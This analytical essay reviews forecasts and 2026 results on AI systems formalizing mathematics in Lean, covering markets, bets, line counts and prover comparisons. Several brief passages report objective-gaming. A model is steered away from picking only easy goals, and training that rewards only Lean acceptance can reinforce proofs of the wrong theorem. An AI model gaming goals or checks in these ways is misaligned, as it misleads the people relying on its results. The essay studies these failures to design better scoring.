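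By January 2026, Urban had shortened his forecast to months. In *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, Urban (2026) considers it "quite possible" that most reasonably written textbooks and papers would have formal versions that year, but adds "Or perhaps not". His evidence was an experiment that almost anyone could repeat. He gave ChatGPT a topology textbook and a proof checker, and a short script sent the same instruction each time the model stopped, between 1,000 and 2,000 times. The two weeks cost him about $100 in subscription fees, although a tool that prices the usage at ordinary rates showed more than $2,500. The proof checker, Megalodon, is so obscure that the model can't have seen much code for it in training.

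The run also had weaknesses. At first the model sometimes formalized a special case instead of the general theorem, another instance of the fidelity problem. One major theorem required facts about infinite sums of functions that the textbook hadn't yet covered. The model spent almost four hours writing out the sum term by term before it went back and formalized the missing theory.

In April, *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) described a complete formalization of the same textbook, with 806 results in 24 working days, and presented it as support for Urban's forecast. Urban co-wrote the paper, so this isn't an independent endorsement. People still had to step in, often to stop the model from picking only easy goals.

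The forecast of "most" by the end of 2026 was wrong for papers. OpenAI formalized fewer than half of the main results in its own October release, and Xena's statements, which come without proofs, cover only a fifth of recent *Annals* papers. Urban was right that AI could formalize well-written textbooks, though few people have yet used it to do so.

### What the forecasting platforms expected

Manifold is a prediction market where people bet play money, so the price of a question serves as a probability. Metaculus collects forecasts from its users and publishes the median.

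Three Manifold questions set different conditions for success. *Will Fermat's last theorem proof be completely formalized in Lean in 2026* requires mathlib to accept a full proof by the end of 2026. *Which theorems will be formally proven in Lean* runs to the end of 2028 and also allows a proof in a public repository that the Lean community has accepted. *Will we have a formalized proof of the Modularity theorem by 2029-05-01* covers the general theorem behind Wiles's work and allows any proof assistant.

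Other questions are about finding proofs. Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X* takes its conjectures from a Wikipedia list. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is about the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize Problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, and requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

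| Event | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem in mathlib by the end of 2026 | Manifold, 8 March 2026: 11% | Manifold, 9 May 2026: 9% | a full proof exists, but not in a form that meets mathlib's rules |
| Fermat's Last Theorem proved in Lean by the end of 2028 | Manifold, 30 October 2025: 78% | Manifold, 19 April 2026: 63% | conditions apparently met in August |
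| Modularity theorem formalized by May 2029 | Manifold, 2 July 2025: 65% | Manifold, 14 October 2025: 74% | Claude proved only the cases that Fermat requires |
| AI solves one of 129 conjectures before 2027 | Manifold, 29 October 2025: 18% | Manifold, 18 April 2026: 29% | depends on AI's share in the Riemann proof |
| AI solves a Millennium problem alone and a journal publishes it | Metaculus, 22 December 2024: median January 2037 | Metaculus, 22 January 2025: median December 2033 | two claimed solutions, with independence and publication still at issue |

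The prices on both questions about Fermat's Last Theorem fell in the months before Claude proved it. The falls are weak evidence, since between 13 and 22 people had traded on each question and a single bet could move the price, but the traders evidently did not expect the proof.

The 9 percent may still turn out to have been a good forecast. The question's creator declined in January to change the conditions, so a complete, verified proof outside mathlib doesn't count. The traders were in effect betting on whether the proof would be reusable and whether mathlib's reviewers would be patient enough to work through it, so the price was a poor forecast of what AI could do.

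Traders in these markets also thought formalizing an old proof was more likely than AI finding a new one. In October 2025 they put the chance of a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by the end of 2028 at 78 percent, and the chance of AI solving one of the 129 conjectures by then at 42 percent. Six months later the figures were 63 and 50 percent, so the gap had narrowed from 36 points to 13. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem eventually came only three months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

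The question about the 129 conjectures shows how hard such forecasts are to settle. A proof by a person and an AI system together probably won't count unless the AI did more than 90 percent of the work. Nobody has measured Claude's share of the work on the Riemann proof. Metaculus's phrase "operating independently" raises the same difficulty. Its journal requirement adds a delay unrelated to AI, and a journal can't easily review a proof that is almost entirely Lean code.

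The median for that Metaculus question moved by three years in one month, while the number of forecasters rose from 10 to 14. A simpler Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI*, had 225 forecasters in late December 2024, with a median of 40 percent and a range from 20 to 65 percent. That median was higher than one might expect, given that AI had not yet won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

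A much easier question on Manifold, *Will Terence Tao publish a Math paper...*, resolved to yes on 6 November, more than a year before its deadline. It required only that Tao credit AI with a result in a paper before 2028. Another Manifold market, *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet*, is about the order in which AI abilities arrive. None of these questions is about how many new papers come with a formal proof, though that number would be easy to count.

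### Litt's bet on papers of the highest standard

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto with a reputation as a skeptic, made a bet in March 2025 with Tamay Besiroglu. In Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), Litt explains that he bet against AI autonomously producing papers on a level with the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts, by 2030. He gave Besiroglu odds of 3:1. If AI succeeds, Litt pays three units, and if it fails he receives one. With a probability *p* of success, he breaks even when

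3*p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 1/4.

Litt presumably thought the chance was below 25 percent, and Besiroglu thought it was higher. Besiroglu has a commercial interest in the subject as a co-founder of Mechanize, which sells training environments for AI models.

Besiroglu (2025) opened a market on the bet, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, with more precise terms. It requires number theory papers that meet the *Annals*' 2025 standard, produced with no detailed mathematical guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper. The deadline is March 2030, and Litt is the judge. The market's price was 63 percent in October 2025, 56 percent that December and 63 percent again by April 2026, when it had 293 traders. The traders gave AI a much better chance than Litt's odds implied, and they had reached that view before the breakthroughs of 2026.

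Litt changed his mind within about a year. In an interview that The Algorithmic Bridge (2026) dates to January 2026, he told Epoch AI that the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as easy or medium Olympiad problems. He thought the main obstacle was that models could not do work that takes a person six months, and he considered them especially weak in algebraic geometry and number theory. But he had also predicted that within a year AI would settle "mildly interesting" conjectures, meaning conjectures somebody had stated in print and cared about. The counterexample to Erdős's conjecture in May easily met that standard.

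Soon after the interview, mathematicians tested AI on First Proof, a set of ten research problems. AI systems solved as many as eight at least partially. Litt told Scientific American that this was better than he had expected, but that he did not expect to be "useless" in five years and looked forward to doing his best work with the new tools. In February he wrote that he now expected to lose the bet. By August he was less cheerful, and told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) there was a chance of a world with "no high-quality mathematics research", in which human expertise is lost.

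The bet requires a paper of *Annals* quality, which has to be correct and important and explain its ideas, but it does not require a formal proof. Alpöge's release of the Riemann proof does not clearly win the bet for Besiroglu, because it had little explanation, the proof's cost is unknown, and Alpöge worked on it with Claude. This is so even though the theorem is more important than almost anything the *Annals* has published. Formalization could help Litt judge the bet, since he could use Lean to settle whether a paper is correct and would then only have to decide whether it is good.

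### Predictions for 2026 and the years after

In his February 2026 talk, Shafto divided the history of AI mathematics into "ages". An age of machine learning began in December 2021, followed by ages named after the Olympiad (January 2024), Erdős's problems (December 2025) and First Proof (February 2026). The last two ages were named after the Fields Medal and the Millennium Prize, and he apparently dated them "2026?" and "2027-2028?" respectively. If so, the Millennium age came early, since OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026 and Alpöge released the Riemann proof in November. Whether AI has reached the level of a Fields medalist is a matter of opinion.

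Shafto's ladder is about discovery, and he gave no date for routine formalization. He presented formalization as a way to relieve the people who check AI's work, whom he called a "bottleneck". He listed four unsolved problems, including whether a formal statement means the same as the original and how to turn a formal proof back into something people can use. Michael Rubinstein faced the latter problem when he tried to explain the Riemann proof to his colleagues. Shafto has a professional interest too, and he advertised his DARPA program in the talk.

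*Forward looking*, a blog post apparently written in early 2026, predicts that by the end of the year AI will be better than the median professional mathematician at both producing and checking research-level proofs in ordinary language. The prediction explicitly excludes work in Lean, and if it came true, there would be less need for formalization. The post also gives outcomes that would refute the prediction, such as 2026 bringing no flood of AI-generated proofs, or most of them turning out to be bad.

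OpenAI's 722 manuscripts look like a flood. The company withdrew or revised 17 of them (2.4 percent) within a day, but one day is too short for a thorough review. Testing the claim about checking would require a trial in which AI systems and mathematicians look for errors in the same proofs. If the claim is true, many authors might settle for an AI referee's report and never ask for a Lean file. They would then rely on the AI referee's judgment instead of a proof checker.

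### Formal proofs alongside papers

The prediction closest to routine formalization came from Mr Proof (2025), a pseudonymous user of the Lean community's chat, in *Maths in 5 years time*. A mathematician would write a paper as usual and give it to an AI system before submitting it to a journal. The system would formalize the proof and give the mathematician a short list of the definitions it had to create, to check. The timeline is five years in the title but three in the text, which puts the deadline at 2030 or 2028.

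The post ends with an algorithm that assigns mathematicians "social credit scores" and with a ban on human mathematicians, and another user took it for a parody. But the first half describes the 2026 trials on ordinary papers quite well, including the fact that people still had to check the definitions. In fields with good libraries, 2028 looks achievable if the list of definitions is short and the author can read them.

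One objection was that researchers would formalize as they went along, to keep track of details, rather than wait until a paper was finished. Some AI systems now work roughly this way. Anthropic reports that Claude has formalized many of its recent results while still proving them, and that it seems to use the partial Lean proofs to test its ideas.

Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, expected AI to take over checking proofs for training models, rather than for refereeing papers. At a forum in September 2025, he discussed reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many solutions and learns from the ones that people have marked as correct. Harris (2025), in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians*, reports that Arora thought AI proof assistants would "soon" replace those human markers, but "soon" is too vague to test.

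Alongside the Fermat proof, Anthropic said it expects that it "will become common" to produce a formal proof with any write-up meant for human readers, but it gave no date. The company has a commercial interest, since it sells the models and subscriptions that would do the work, and it offers mathematicians free or discounted access. Scientific American notes that AI mathematics start-ups have recruited a number of prominent mathematicians, so expert opinion in this field is also less independent than it used to be.

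Several events in 2026 support the forecast. For example, someone had checked the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in Lean before Buzzard woke up the next morning. But OpenAI's October release shows that formalization was not yet standard even at a company that could easily afford it.

Formal proofs are now sometimes released before readable ones. Fortnow observes in Computational Complexity that the Navier–Stokes papers used Lean as a kind of time stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form that others could follow. Anthropic says that a formal proof should not replace an exposition people can understand. But less than three months after the company announced the Fermat proof, one of its employees released the Riemann proof without such an exposition.

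## Which grounds for forecasting held up?

The most reliable ground for forecasting was that computers can check proofs automatically, which suggested that AI would learn to write valid proofs much as it had learned to win board games. Forecasts based on how hard people find formalization did worst, and predicted that Fermat's Last Theorem would be formalized years later than it was. Neither ground helps much in predicting when AI will translate ordinary papers faithfully, or when authors will want it to.

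| Forecaster | Date | Rung | Expected | Ground | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 2014 | single lemmas (80% of two libraries) | by 2034 | past success rates | ahead of the trend |
| Szegedy | 2020 | none in particular | no date | translating and proving improve each other | AI formalizes well, cause unclear |
| Urban | 2021 | showcase (Fermat) | by 2050 | personal judgment | August 2026 |
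| Buzzard | 2024 | showcase (Fermat, in part) | 2029 | a human team's schedule | full proof in August 2026 |
| Tao | about 2024 | help with an author's own papers | about 2029 | falling effort | single lemmas by June 2026, whole papers open |
| Borcherds | about 2024 | existing literature | "pretty close" | chess, for AI in general | capability largely there, most of the work not done |
| Kontorovich | 2025 | existing literature | not without AI | growth of libraries | AI code has outgrown mathlib, backlog remains |
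| Urban | January 2026 | most textbooks and papers | 2026 | a two-week experiment | too early for papers |
| Manifold traders | April 2026 | showcase (Fermat) | 63% by end of 2028 | not stated | August 2026 |
| Buzzard | September 2026 | most new papers | no date | the Fermat run | open |

### Extrapolating from human-written libraries

Van Doorn (2025), in *2 million*, announced that mathlib had reached 2 million lines on 28 October 2025. Buzzard's count the following July was 2.3 million, so the library had grown by about 1,100 lines a day. At that pace its contributors would need more than 30 years to write another 13 million lines, the length of Claude's Fermat proof. The actual rates were very different:

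- mathlib: 2.3 million lines in nine years, or about 700 a day;
- GPT-5.6 Sol on the Erdős counterexample: 1.2 million lines in three weeks, or about 57,000 a day;
- Claude on Fermat's Last Theorem: 13 million lines in 11 days, or about 1.2 million a day.

Sol wrote about 80 times as fast as mathlib's contributors had on average, and Claude about 1,700 times as fast. Nobody could have predicted these speeds by extrapolating from human output, because the increase came from AI systems.

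The slow growth of libraries was still a good reason to think that people alone would never catch up. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), based on a lecture from the week after the Fermat announcement, argues that formalization can't keep pace with mathematics by relying on "armies of undergraduates", so someone has to train a language model to translate papers into Lean. It presents this as necessary but gives no date.

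### Why line counts exaggerate the gain

Some of Claude's 13 million lines can easily be excluded from the count. Anthropic counts about 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. About 7 percent of those came from the failed attempts before the 11 days began, which leaves 9.8 million. If a fifth of the remainder is verbatim copies, as Claude's own review of the proof files suggests, 7.8 million lines are left. That is about 710,000 a day, still 1,000 times mathlib's daily average. Mathlib's total is inflated too. Buzzard had heard that more than 300,000 of its first 2 million lines were blank.

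The quality of the proofs is harder to correct for. Buzzard reports on the Xena Project blog that the Fermat code has less than six times as many lines as mathlib but takes nearly 20 times as long to compile. Each line therefore takes more than three times as long on average, perhaps because the proofs are clumsy, though harder mathematics could also be part of the reason. Mathlib's contributors spend much of their time choosing general definitions and shortening one another's proofs, which lowers their line count and makes the library more useful.

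Lines per day also depend on how many agents a company runs. If Anthropic had run twice as many, the rate might have doubled without the AI getting any better.

Supervised projects suggest a much smaller gain. Slides from the Lean FRO describe how Ilya Sergey, at the National University of Singapore, used Claude to verify part of Move, a language for writing smart contracts. The work produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. At 21 working days a month, that is a speed-up of four to five times. This figure may understate the gain from the systems of late 2026, because the project used older Claude models, concerned software, and needed a person for the novel proof strategies. But it measures the time AI saved a person, which matters more to an author than the amount of text AI wrote.

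A project listed on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, reports its inputs more fully than most. In March 2026, a mathematician and several AI agents spent 10 days formalizing a theorem about the steady states of a plasma. The result was 10,445 lines long and took 229 human prompts, 2.8 billion tokens and about $6,300. The project's instructions tell the agents that the goal is "to make an honest formalization of the main theorem", not to remove every `sorry`.

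A better unit for that goal would be the number of results in the original text whose formalization an expert has judged faithful, per dollar and per hour of human attention. Paper2Lean used about 2.2 billion tokens on its 20 papers and produced 473 faithful items, or roughly 4.7 million tokens per item. Long-winded proofs would not raise such a count, but a separate test would still be needed of whether other people can reuse the code. One way to test this is to judge the code by mathlib's conventions, as *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) did in its expert review of a semi-autonomous formalization.

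### What experts knew about the effort

Experts had good reasons to think formalization was slow. Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that* reports that Hales worked on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture from 2003 to 2014. Imperial College London's project page for *Fermat's Last Theorem* lists September 2029 as the end of Buzzard's funding. On 8 April 2026, four months before Claude finished the Fermat proof, Buzzard told a workshop only that autoformalization "might help further along the line" (*What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, 2026).

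Forecasts based on experience were more accurate where people still did the work. Buzzard's estimate for the formal *Annals* statements was off by only a few months, whereas the schedule for Fermat's Last Theorem was off by three years, even though it covered only part of the proof. Experts understood the human effort well but wrongly assumed that formalization would continue to require it.

### The comparison with games

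OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems*, about an early Lean prover, compares formal mathematics to the games at which AI had excelled, because in both a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. The prover searched for proofs, trained on the ones it found and tried again. After eight rounds it solved 41.2 percent of a set of school competition problems, up from the previous record of 29.3 percent. In 2025 two systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with Lean proofs, so the comparison held up well for proving.

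The comparison with games works less well for formalization, because the rules of chess fix both the starting position and what counts as a win. A formalizer first has to write the statement to be proved, and can write the wrong one and still prove it, as Paper2Lean sometimes did. The comparison therefore gave forecasters reason to expect valid proofs, but not faithful statements.

*Calabi-Yau at 50* calls the compiler an "incorruptible referee", which is a little too generous given the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture and the bug that Trail of Bits exploited. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard guarded against such failures when he checked the Fermat code by having an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent found about 100 lines, which turned out to define a convenience tactic. Bugs in the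 checker are a smaller problem for the forecast than unfaithful statements, because programmers can fix a bug once for everybody, while every new paper has new statements to check.

### Extrapolating benchmark scores

Urban's 2014 bet is the best test of this method. A straight line through his provers' success rates on the Mizar library in 2003 and 2014 gives about 57 percent for 2021. The provers reached 75 percent, although with longer time limits, so the extrapolation correctly predicted improvement but underestimated its speed.

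Scores rose faster still in 2026. On lean-eval's public *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, ByteDance's Seed Prover led on 1 June with 45 problems solved, and Axiom Math's prover led on 2 September with 264. This nearly sixfold rise is hard to extrapolate because the organizers add new problems and the participants decide how much computing to use.

The problems also test only part of what formalization requires. Lean-eval favors problems that have a published solution and can be stated using mathlib's existing definitions and perhaps a page of extra setup. It also supplies the statements, so a perfect score would show that AI can prove hard theorems in Lean but not that it can correctly define, say, a Fukaya category.

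Fermat's Last Theorem has a short statement and a published proof, so it closely fits lean-eval's description, and rising scores were a reasonable sign that a showcase was near. But the scores could not measure whether dozens of agents would manage to work together for 11 days. Claude's first attempts failed because the agents did not manage to work together, and The Next Web attributes the later success to the Prove2Me platform rather than to a better model.

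### Feedback between translating and proving

Szegedy expected AI systems to get better at translating mathematics into formal language and at proving theorems by training on their own successes. OpenAI's early prover did improve by training on its own proofs, but it did no translating, because people had collected the formal statements by hand. Anthropic describes the Fermat model only as a general-purpose research model, which leaves open whether it had trained on its own formalizations. AI systems did become good at both tasks, but that is weak evidence that training on their own successes was the reason.

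The evidence is clearer for a simpler kind of feedback, in which a finished formalization makes the next one easier without any retraining. LeanMarathon reused its own earlier work this way, and Axiom Math hopes for the same effect across a whole field. In UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*, the company's Ashwin Swaminathan says that researchers who want to check new work in algebraic geometry now have a foundation to build on. Axiom Math's founder, Karina Hong, adds that the library must be reliable if agents are to extend it without carrying early engineering mistakes forward. Reusing a formalization can also spread an unfaithful definition to later work.

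### Too late for Fermat, too early for papers

Urban's forecasts show why one can't correct for past caution by moving every date earlier. His date for Fermat's Last Theorem was decades too late, but his January 2026 forecast for papers was too early, so moving it earlier would have made it worse.

A company needs only one success to have a showcase. Suppose an AI system has a 20 percent chance of formalizing any given famous theorem, independent of its results on others. A company that tries ten theorems has a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent, of formalizing at least one. At the same rate, an author who wants one particular paper formalized has a 20 percent chance. The company can also try again after a failure and pay for a very large run.

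The correction applies to writing proofs, but not yet to tasks that depend on human readers. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem can also work on ordinary papers, and falling prices will make more of those papers affordable to formalize. But Mathlib does not accept AI reviews, according to The Next Web, and has around 3,000 open contributions, more than 600 of them in the active review queue. At the library's recent pace of growth, reviewers would need about 19 years to admit the 7.8 million lines of the Fermat proof that remain after the corrections, though a polished version would be much shorter.

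This bottleneck may not be permanent. Experts were wrong about Fermat's Last Theorem because they assumed that people would keep writing the proofs, and a forecaster who assumes that people will keep checking all the statements could be wrong in the same way. But AI systems get no automatic feedback on whether a statement has the right meaning, so progress on fidelity may well be slower.

### The forecasts that people remember

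People repeat forecasts that came true and forget the others. In *The “Artificial Mathematician” Objection*, Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2017) report Reuben Hersh's recollection that the logician Paul Cohen predicted about forty years earlier that computers would one day replace mathematicians. Cohen gave no date, so his forecast can never be proved wrong, even though it could come true, and it looks more impressive with every AI breakthrough.

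Luck also produces apparent successes. If ten people each pick a different year between 2025 and 2034 for an event that happens in that decade, one of them will be right whatever method they used. The fairest evidence comes from bets and market questions, which stay on record even when the forecasts are wrong. Manifold, for example, still displays its traders' falling odds on Fermat's Last Theorem. There are too few such records to rank the five methods with much confidence.

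### What would settle the remaining forecasts

The forecast that AI would formalize whole papers before submission, by 2028 or 2030, should be tested on papers that nobody selected for the purpose. Researchers could draw a random sample of a year's new papers in combinatorics or optimization, run a system on them without preparing a library, and have experts read every formal statement. If nine in ten papers had no misstatements, AI would have reached the forecast level in that field. If the share stayed near Paper2Lean's 13 in 20 while provers kept improving, stating results faithfully would look like a separate problem from proving them, and even 2030 would probably be too early.

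For most new papers, the surviving forecasts are Tao's date of about 2029, if read as covering whole papers, and Buzzard's undated prediction of formalization "on the fly". The main measure to track is the share of new papers, excluding those by AI companies, that have a complete Lean proof. A majority by the end of 2029 in fields with good libraries would support Tao's forecast. If the share were still below one in ten although the tools were cheap and accurate, authors evidently would not value a checked proof enough to produce one. In other fields, the share of recent *Annals* theorems that can be stated in Lean, about 20 percent according to Xena, should rise first. If that share stays at about 20 percent, formalization can't become routine across mathematics, however good the provers get.

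Borcherds's forecast about the existing literature depends on whether machine-written libraries are usable. An early test would be to have experts audit a random sample of the definitions in the Stacks formalization, and to count how many mathematicians outside Axiom Math use it to prove new results. If many do, Borcherds was right and Kontorovich's backlog should begin to shrink. If each group instead writes its own definitions of the same objects, the amount of formal code will keep growing without giving mathematicians a shared library.

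## Does the task need a general model, or can a specialised one do it?

Specialised AI systems can prove very hard theorems once someone has stated them in Lean, but it is unclear whether they could formalize a whole paper without a general model. In the broadest direct comparison, a general model assisted by a specialised one got the best results. The question matters to forecasters because, if only general models can formalize papers, routine formalization can't come long before AI that can do many other things.

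Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- General models have formalized research mathematics. This is certainly true. Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, GPT-5.6 Sol formalized the Erdős counterexample, and Paper2Lean and Theo ran on general models too.
- Only general models can do it. This doesn't follow, since the teams may have used general models simply because they were available.
- A specialised system built on a general model is enough. This looks right for proving theorems, but the main comparisons don't test whole papers.

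### The parts of the job

*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 essay from the software verification company Galois, explains why proving theorems is only part of formalizing a paper. Its author wanted to formalize an old paper on concurrent programs and first tried some recent AI provers, but they didn't help because they could only prove individual theorems. The author also had to work out which concepts the theory needed, express them in Lean, break large theorems into lemmas, and find out why Lean had rejected something. Changing one part often required changing others. For example, a theorem might turn out to be false because an earlier definition was wrong, and correcting the definition meant rewriting everything that used it.

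The author then tried Claude Code, a general coding agent, and got about halfway through the plan, with 2,535 lines of Lean. The agent needed constant direction, and the author thought the work had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. The most serious mistakes were conceptual errors in code that still compiled. The agent wrote its misunderstandings into comments and later relied on them.

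The table divides the work a little differently and adds whether Lean can expose a mistake.

| Part of the job | Abilities it mainly draws on | Can Lean expose a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the paper | language, knowledge of the field | no |
| Choosing definitions | mathematics, software design | only indirectly, when an expected lemma fails |
| Filling skipped steps | mathematical reasoning, proof search | yes |
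| Writing Lean | coding | yes |
| Repairing errors | coding, proof search | yes, once Lean has reported the error |
| Managing a large project | planning, memory | partly, because Lean shows what is missing but not whether the plan is good |

A company can train a model by trial and error wherever Lean can detect mistakes, so specialised provers should be strongest in the middle of the table. Reading and choosing definitions are harder to train this way, and general models still struggle with them. *AIProver* reports that the best agent on ShadowBench, a set of research-level statements, produced Lean that compiled for 61.8 percent of them but matched the meaning of only 11.2 percent. It also cites an expert review that found Claude good at repairing individual proofs but poor at definitions.

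### How the two kinds of system work

A specialised prover usually learns by trying to prove many formal statements and training on the proofs that Lean verifies, as OpenAI's early prover did. This only works if some attempts succeed, so it helps to start from a model that can already write some Lean.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, relied on general models from the start. DeepMind combined a language model pretrained on a large body of text with the learning method behind AlphaZero, its chess and Go program. It also used a version of Gemini, its general model, to translate contest problems into Lean for AlphaProof to practice on. At the Olympiad, people translated the problems by hand, and AlphaProof only did the proving.

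Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, handles more of the task. According to Mint, it translates a person's proof into Lean and tries to follow the same steps, correcting small errors and filling in steps the author skipped. *AIProver* lists Aristotle as closed-source. The leaderboard entries for ByteDance's Seed Prover and Axiom Math's Axiom Prover don't name a base model either, so readers can't tell from their scores how much general training contributed to these systems' performance.

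A general coding agent such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex runs on whichever general model the user has chosen and treats Lean as one more programming tool. It writes code, runs the compiler, reads the error messages and tries again. Galois suggests that Lean's strictness, which makes it hard for people to use, helps these agents because they get detailed information about each failure. Claude Code became noticeably better once it had a tool for inspecting unfinished proofs.

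The two approaches increasingly overlap. A specialised prover can have tools and a harness, and a general agent can call a specialised prover when it gets stuck, as the Galois essay proposed.

### The leaderboard and its rules

lean-eval seems to show that specialised systems are ahead, since Seed Prover led the ranking in June 2026 and Axiom Prover in September. Axiom's list in lean-eval includes theorems from recent *Annals* papers. One says that a computer can multiply two *n*-digit numbers in time at most proportional to *n* log *n*. Another says that every smooth closed curve in the plane passes through the corners of some rectangle of any given proportions. These are research results, so proving them in Lean is a considerable achievement even with the statements supplied.

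A few problems also ask for definitions. In one that Axiom Prover solved, participants had to define the genus and the Jacobian of an algebraic curve, then prove a list of properties that largely determine the definitions. This is closer to formalizing a paper than proving a finished statement is. But the problem's creator had already decided which properties a correct definition should have, while someone formalizing a new paper would have to work that out themselves.

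The rules make the leaderboard a poor comparison of general and specialised systems. According to the benchmark's documentation, *Lean Eval*, a problem counts as solved if comparator accepts the proof, so neither computing cost nor human help affects the score. Under the terms in LeanEval's *Submit*, participants themselves report which system produced the proof, and they can keep the proof private if it comes from a private repository. A high score therefore shows that a company got correct proofs, but outsiders may not be able to tell how.

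The choice of problems also affects the ranking. lean-eval's organizer typically dropped any problem that Aristotle could solve with a single query, which puts Aristotle at a disadvantage. The organizer also hoped that most of the problems would at first be too hard for publicly available general models. Axiom Prover's lead is good evidence that it can prove difficult theorems, but weak evidence that general models can't.

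### Three levels of guidance

Cao, Qiu and colleagues, in *Live Lean Triathlon*, compared models under more equal conditions. They gave Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Mistral's Leanstral the same harness, blocked access to the internet, and set them 20 theorems at three levels of guidance:

- With only the formal statement, Claude solved 40 percent.
- With a formal sketch, which adds the main lemmas in Lean but leaves out their proofs, it solved 70 percent.
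- With a blueprint, which adds a detailed proof in ordinary language instead of the lemmas, it also solved 70 percent but needed much more time and money.

Comparing the sketch and the blueprint gives a rough idea of how much time translation adds. Claude finished as many theorems when it had to turn an informal proof into Lean lemmas itself, but it worked more slowly than when someone had already written the lemmas. Formalizing papers requires this translation because they contain ordinary proofs, not Lean sketches.

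DeepSeek did about as well as Claude with either kind of guidance, and it cost less but took longer. With only the formal statement, it eventually solved more theorems than Claude did with a sketch. Cao and colleagues attribute this to DeepSeek's persistence, since Claude tended to give up early on difficult proofs. General models evidently differ a lot in how well they manage a long proof.

Leanstral, which AIProver classes as specialised for Lean, filled some gaps inside proofs but completed very few whole proofs. Cao and colleagues conclude that it can handle individual steps but plans poorly. That fits the idea that planning requires general ability, but Leanstral is also a smaller model, so the comparison can't separate the effects of specialisation and size. There were also only 20 theorems, so each one changes a score by five percentage points.

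Even the blueprint level is easier than formalizing a paper. The team supplied the formal statement and, unlike journal authors, rewrote the informal proofs where an AI agent had trouble with gaps or ambiguities.

### Training a specialist and its harness together

AIProver is a better test of what a specialised system can do, because its developers improved both the model and the harness around it. They started from a newer version of the same model, Leanstral-1.5, which has 119 billion parameters and which anyone can download. They then repeated a cycle:

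1. A general coding agent rewrites the harness after reading how earlier versions performed.
2. The model works on training problems in the new harness, and automatic checks score the results.
3. The search accepts the new harness if it beats the best so far. It also keeps a record of rejected versions so that the coding agent can avoid repeating them.
4. The model trains inside the best harness, and the search for a better one begins again.

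Training a model only on whether Lean accepts its proofs can reward it for proving the wrong theorem, and the scoring addresses this problem. Suppose the model makes four attempts at one passage. Two don't compile, one gives a complete proof of the wrong theorem, and one states the right theorem but leaves a gap in the proof.

| Attempt | Reward from Lean's verdict alone | Reward in AIProver |
|---|---|---|
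| does not compile | 0 | 0.05 |
| does not compile | 0 | 0.05 |
| wrong theorem, complete proof | 1 | 0.30 |
| right theorem, gap in the proof | 0 | 0.50 |
| average | 0.25 | 0.225 |

Training reinforces attempts that score above average. If the reward depends only on whether Lean accepts the proof, the proof of the wrong theorem is the only attempt that does. With AIProver's rewards, the attempt at the right theorem has the largest advantage, 0.275, compared with 0.075 for the wrong one.

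The software checks whether a statement is right by trying to prove that it and a trusted Lean version imply each other. Any two provable theorems imply each other, so this check is useful only if its automatic tactics are too weak to prove the theorems outright. A new concept that nobody has formalized has no trusted version, so this kind of training can't directly teach a model to define it.

### What AIProver achieved

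The developers tested AIProver and 39 other systems on 771 passages, each a theorem with its proof. For 700 of them, Claude had rewritten formal proofs from the library of the proof assistant Mizar as ordinary prose. The other 71 came from a logic textbook. Each system had four attempts per passage. An attempt succeeded if it compiled without gaps and two general AI models judged that it stated the right theorem.

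| System | Compiled | Complete and judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Leanstral-1.5 with tools | 27.4% | 12.6% |
| Leanstral-1.5 in the starting harness | 57.6% | 15.7% |
| Leanstral-1.5 in an evolved harness | 84.4% | 22.6% |
| AIProver after the full training | 94.8% | 36.7% |
| Aristotle | 43.2% | 18.4% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| Codex with AIProver | 98.7% | 62.4% |
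| Claude Code with AIProver | 100% | 79.8% |

The first four rows show what each addition contributed. Better harnesses alone tripled the share of results that compiled, but raised the share that were both faithful and complete by only 10 percentage points. Training the model in the evolved harness raised that second share by another 14 points. A preliminary step trained the model to represent a passage and its Lean version in similar ways. This lowered the share of complete results from 3.0 to 1.4 percent when the model was tested without tools. *AIProver* presents the step as preparation for the later training.

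On its own, the trained specialist did slightly better than Codex and worse than Claude Code, but in number theory it beat both, scoring 67 percent against 62 and 57. A specialised system can therefore compete with strong general ones on single theorems, even when it has to write the statement itself.

Older specialised provers did very badly. Goedel-Prover-V2 produced code that compiled for 45.0 percent of the passages but succeeded on only 0.4 percent. It was trained to prove formal statements, but here it had to read prose and write the statement. The best combination of an older translator and a separate prover reached 3.9 percent. However, these models are much smaller than Leanstral, and DeepSeek-V3.2, a general model with 685 billion parameters, also did badly, reaching 2.2 percent without tools.

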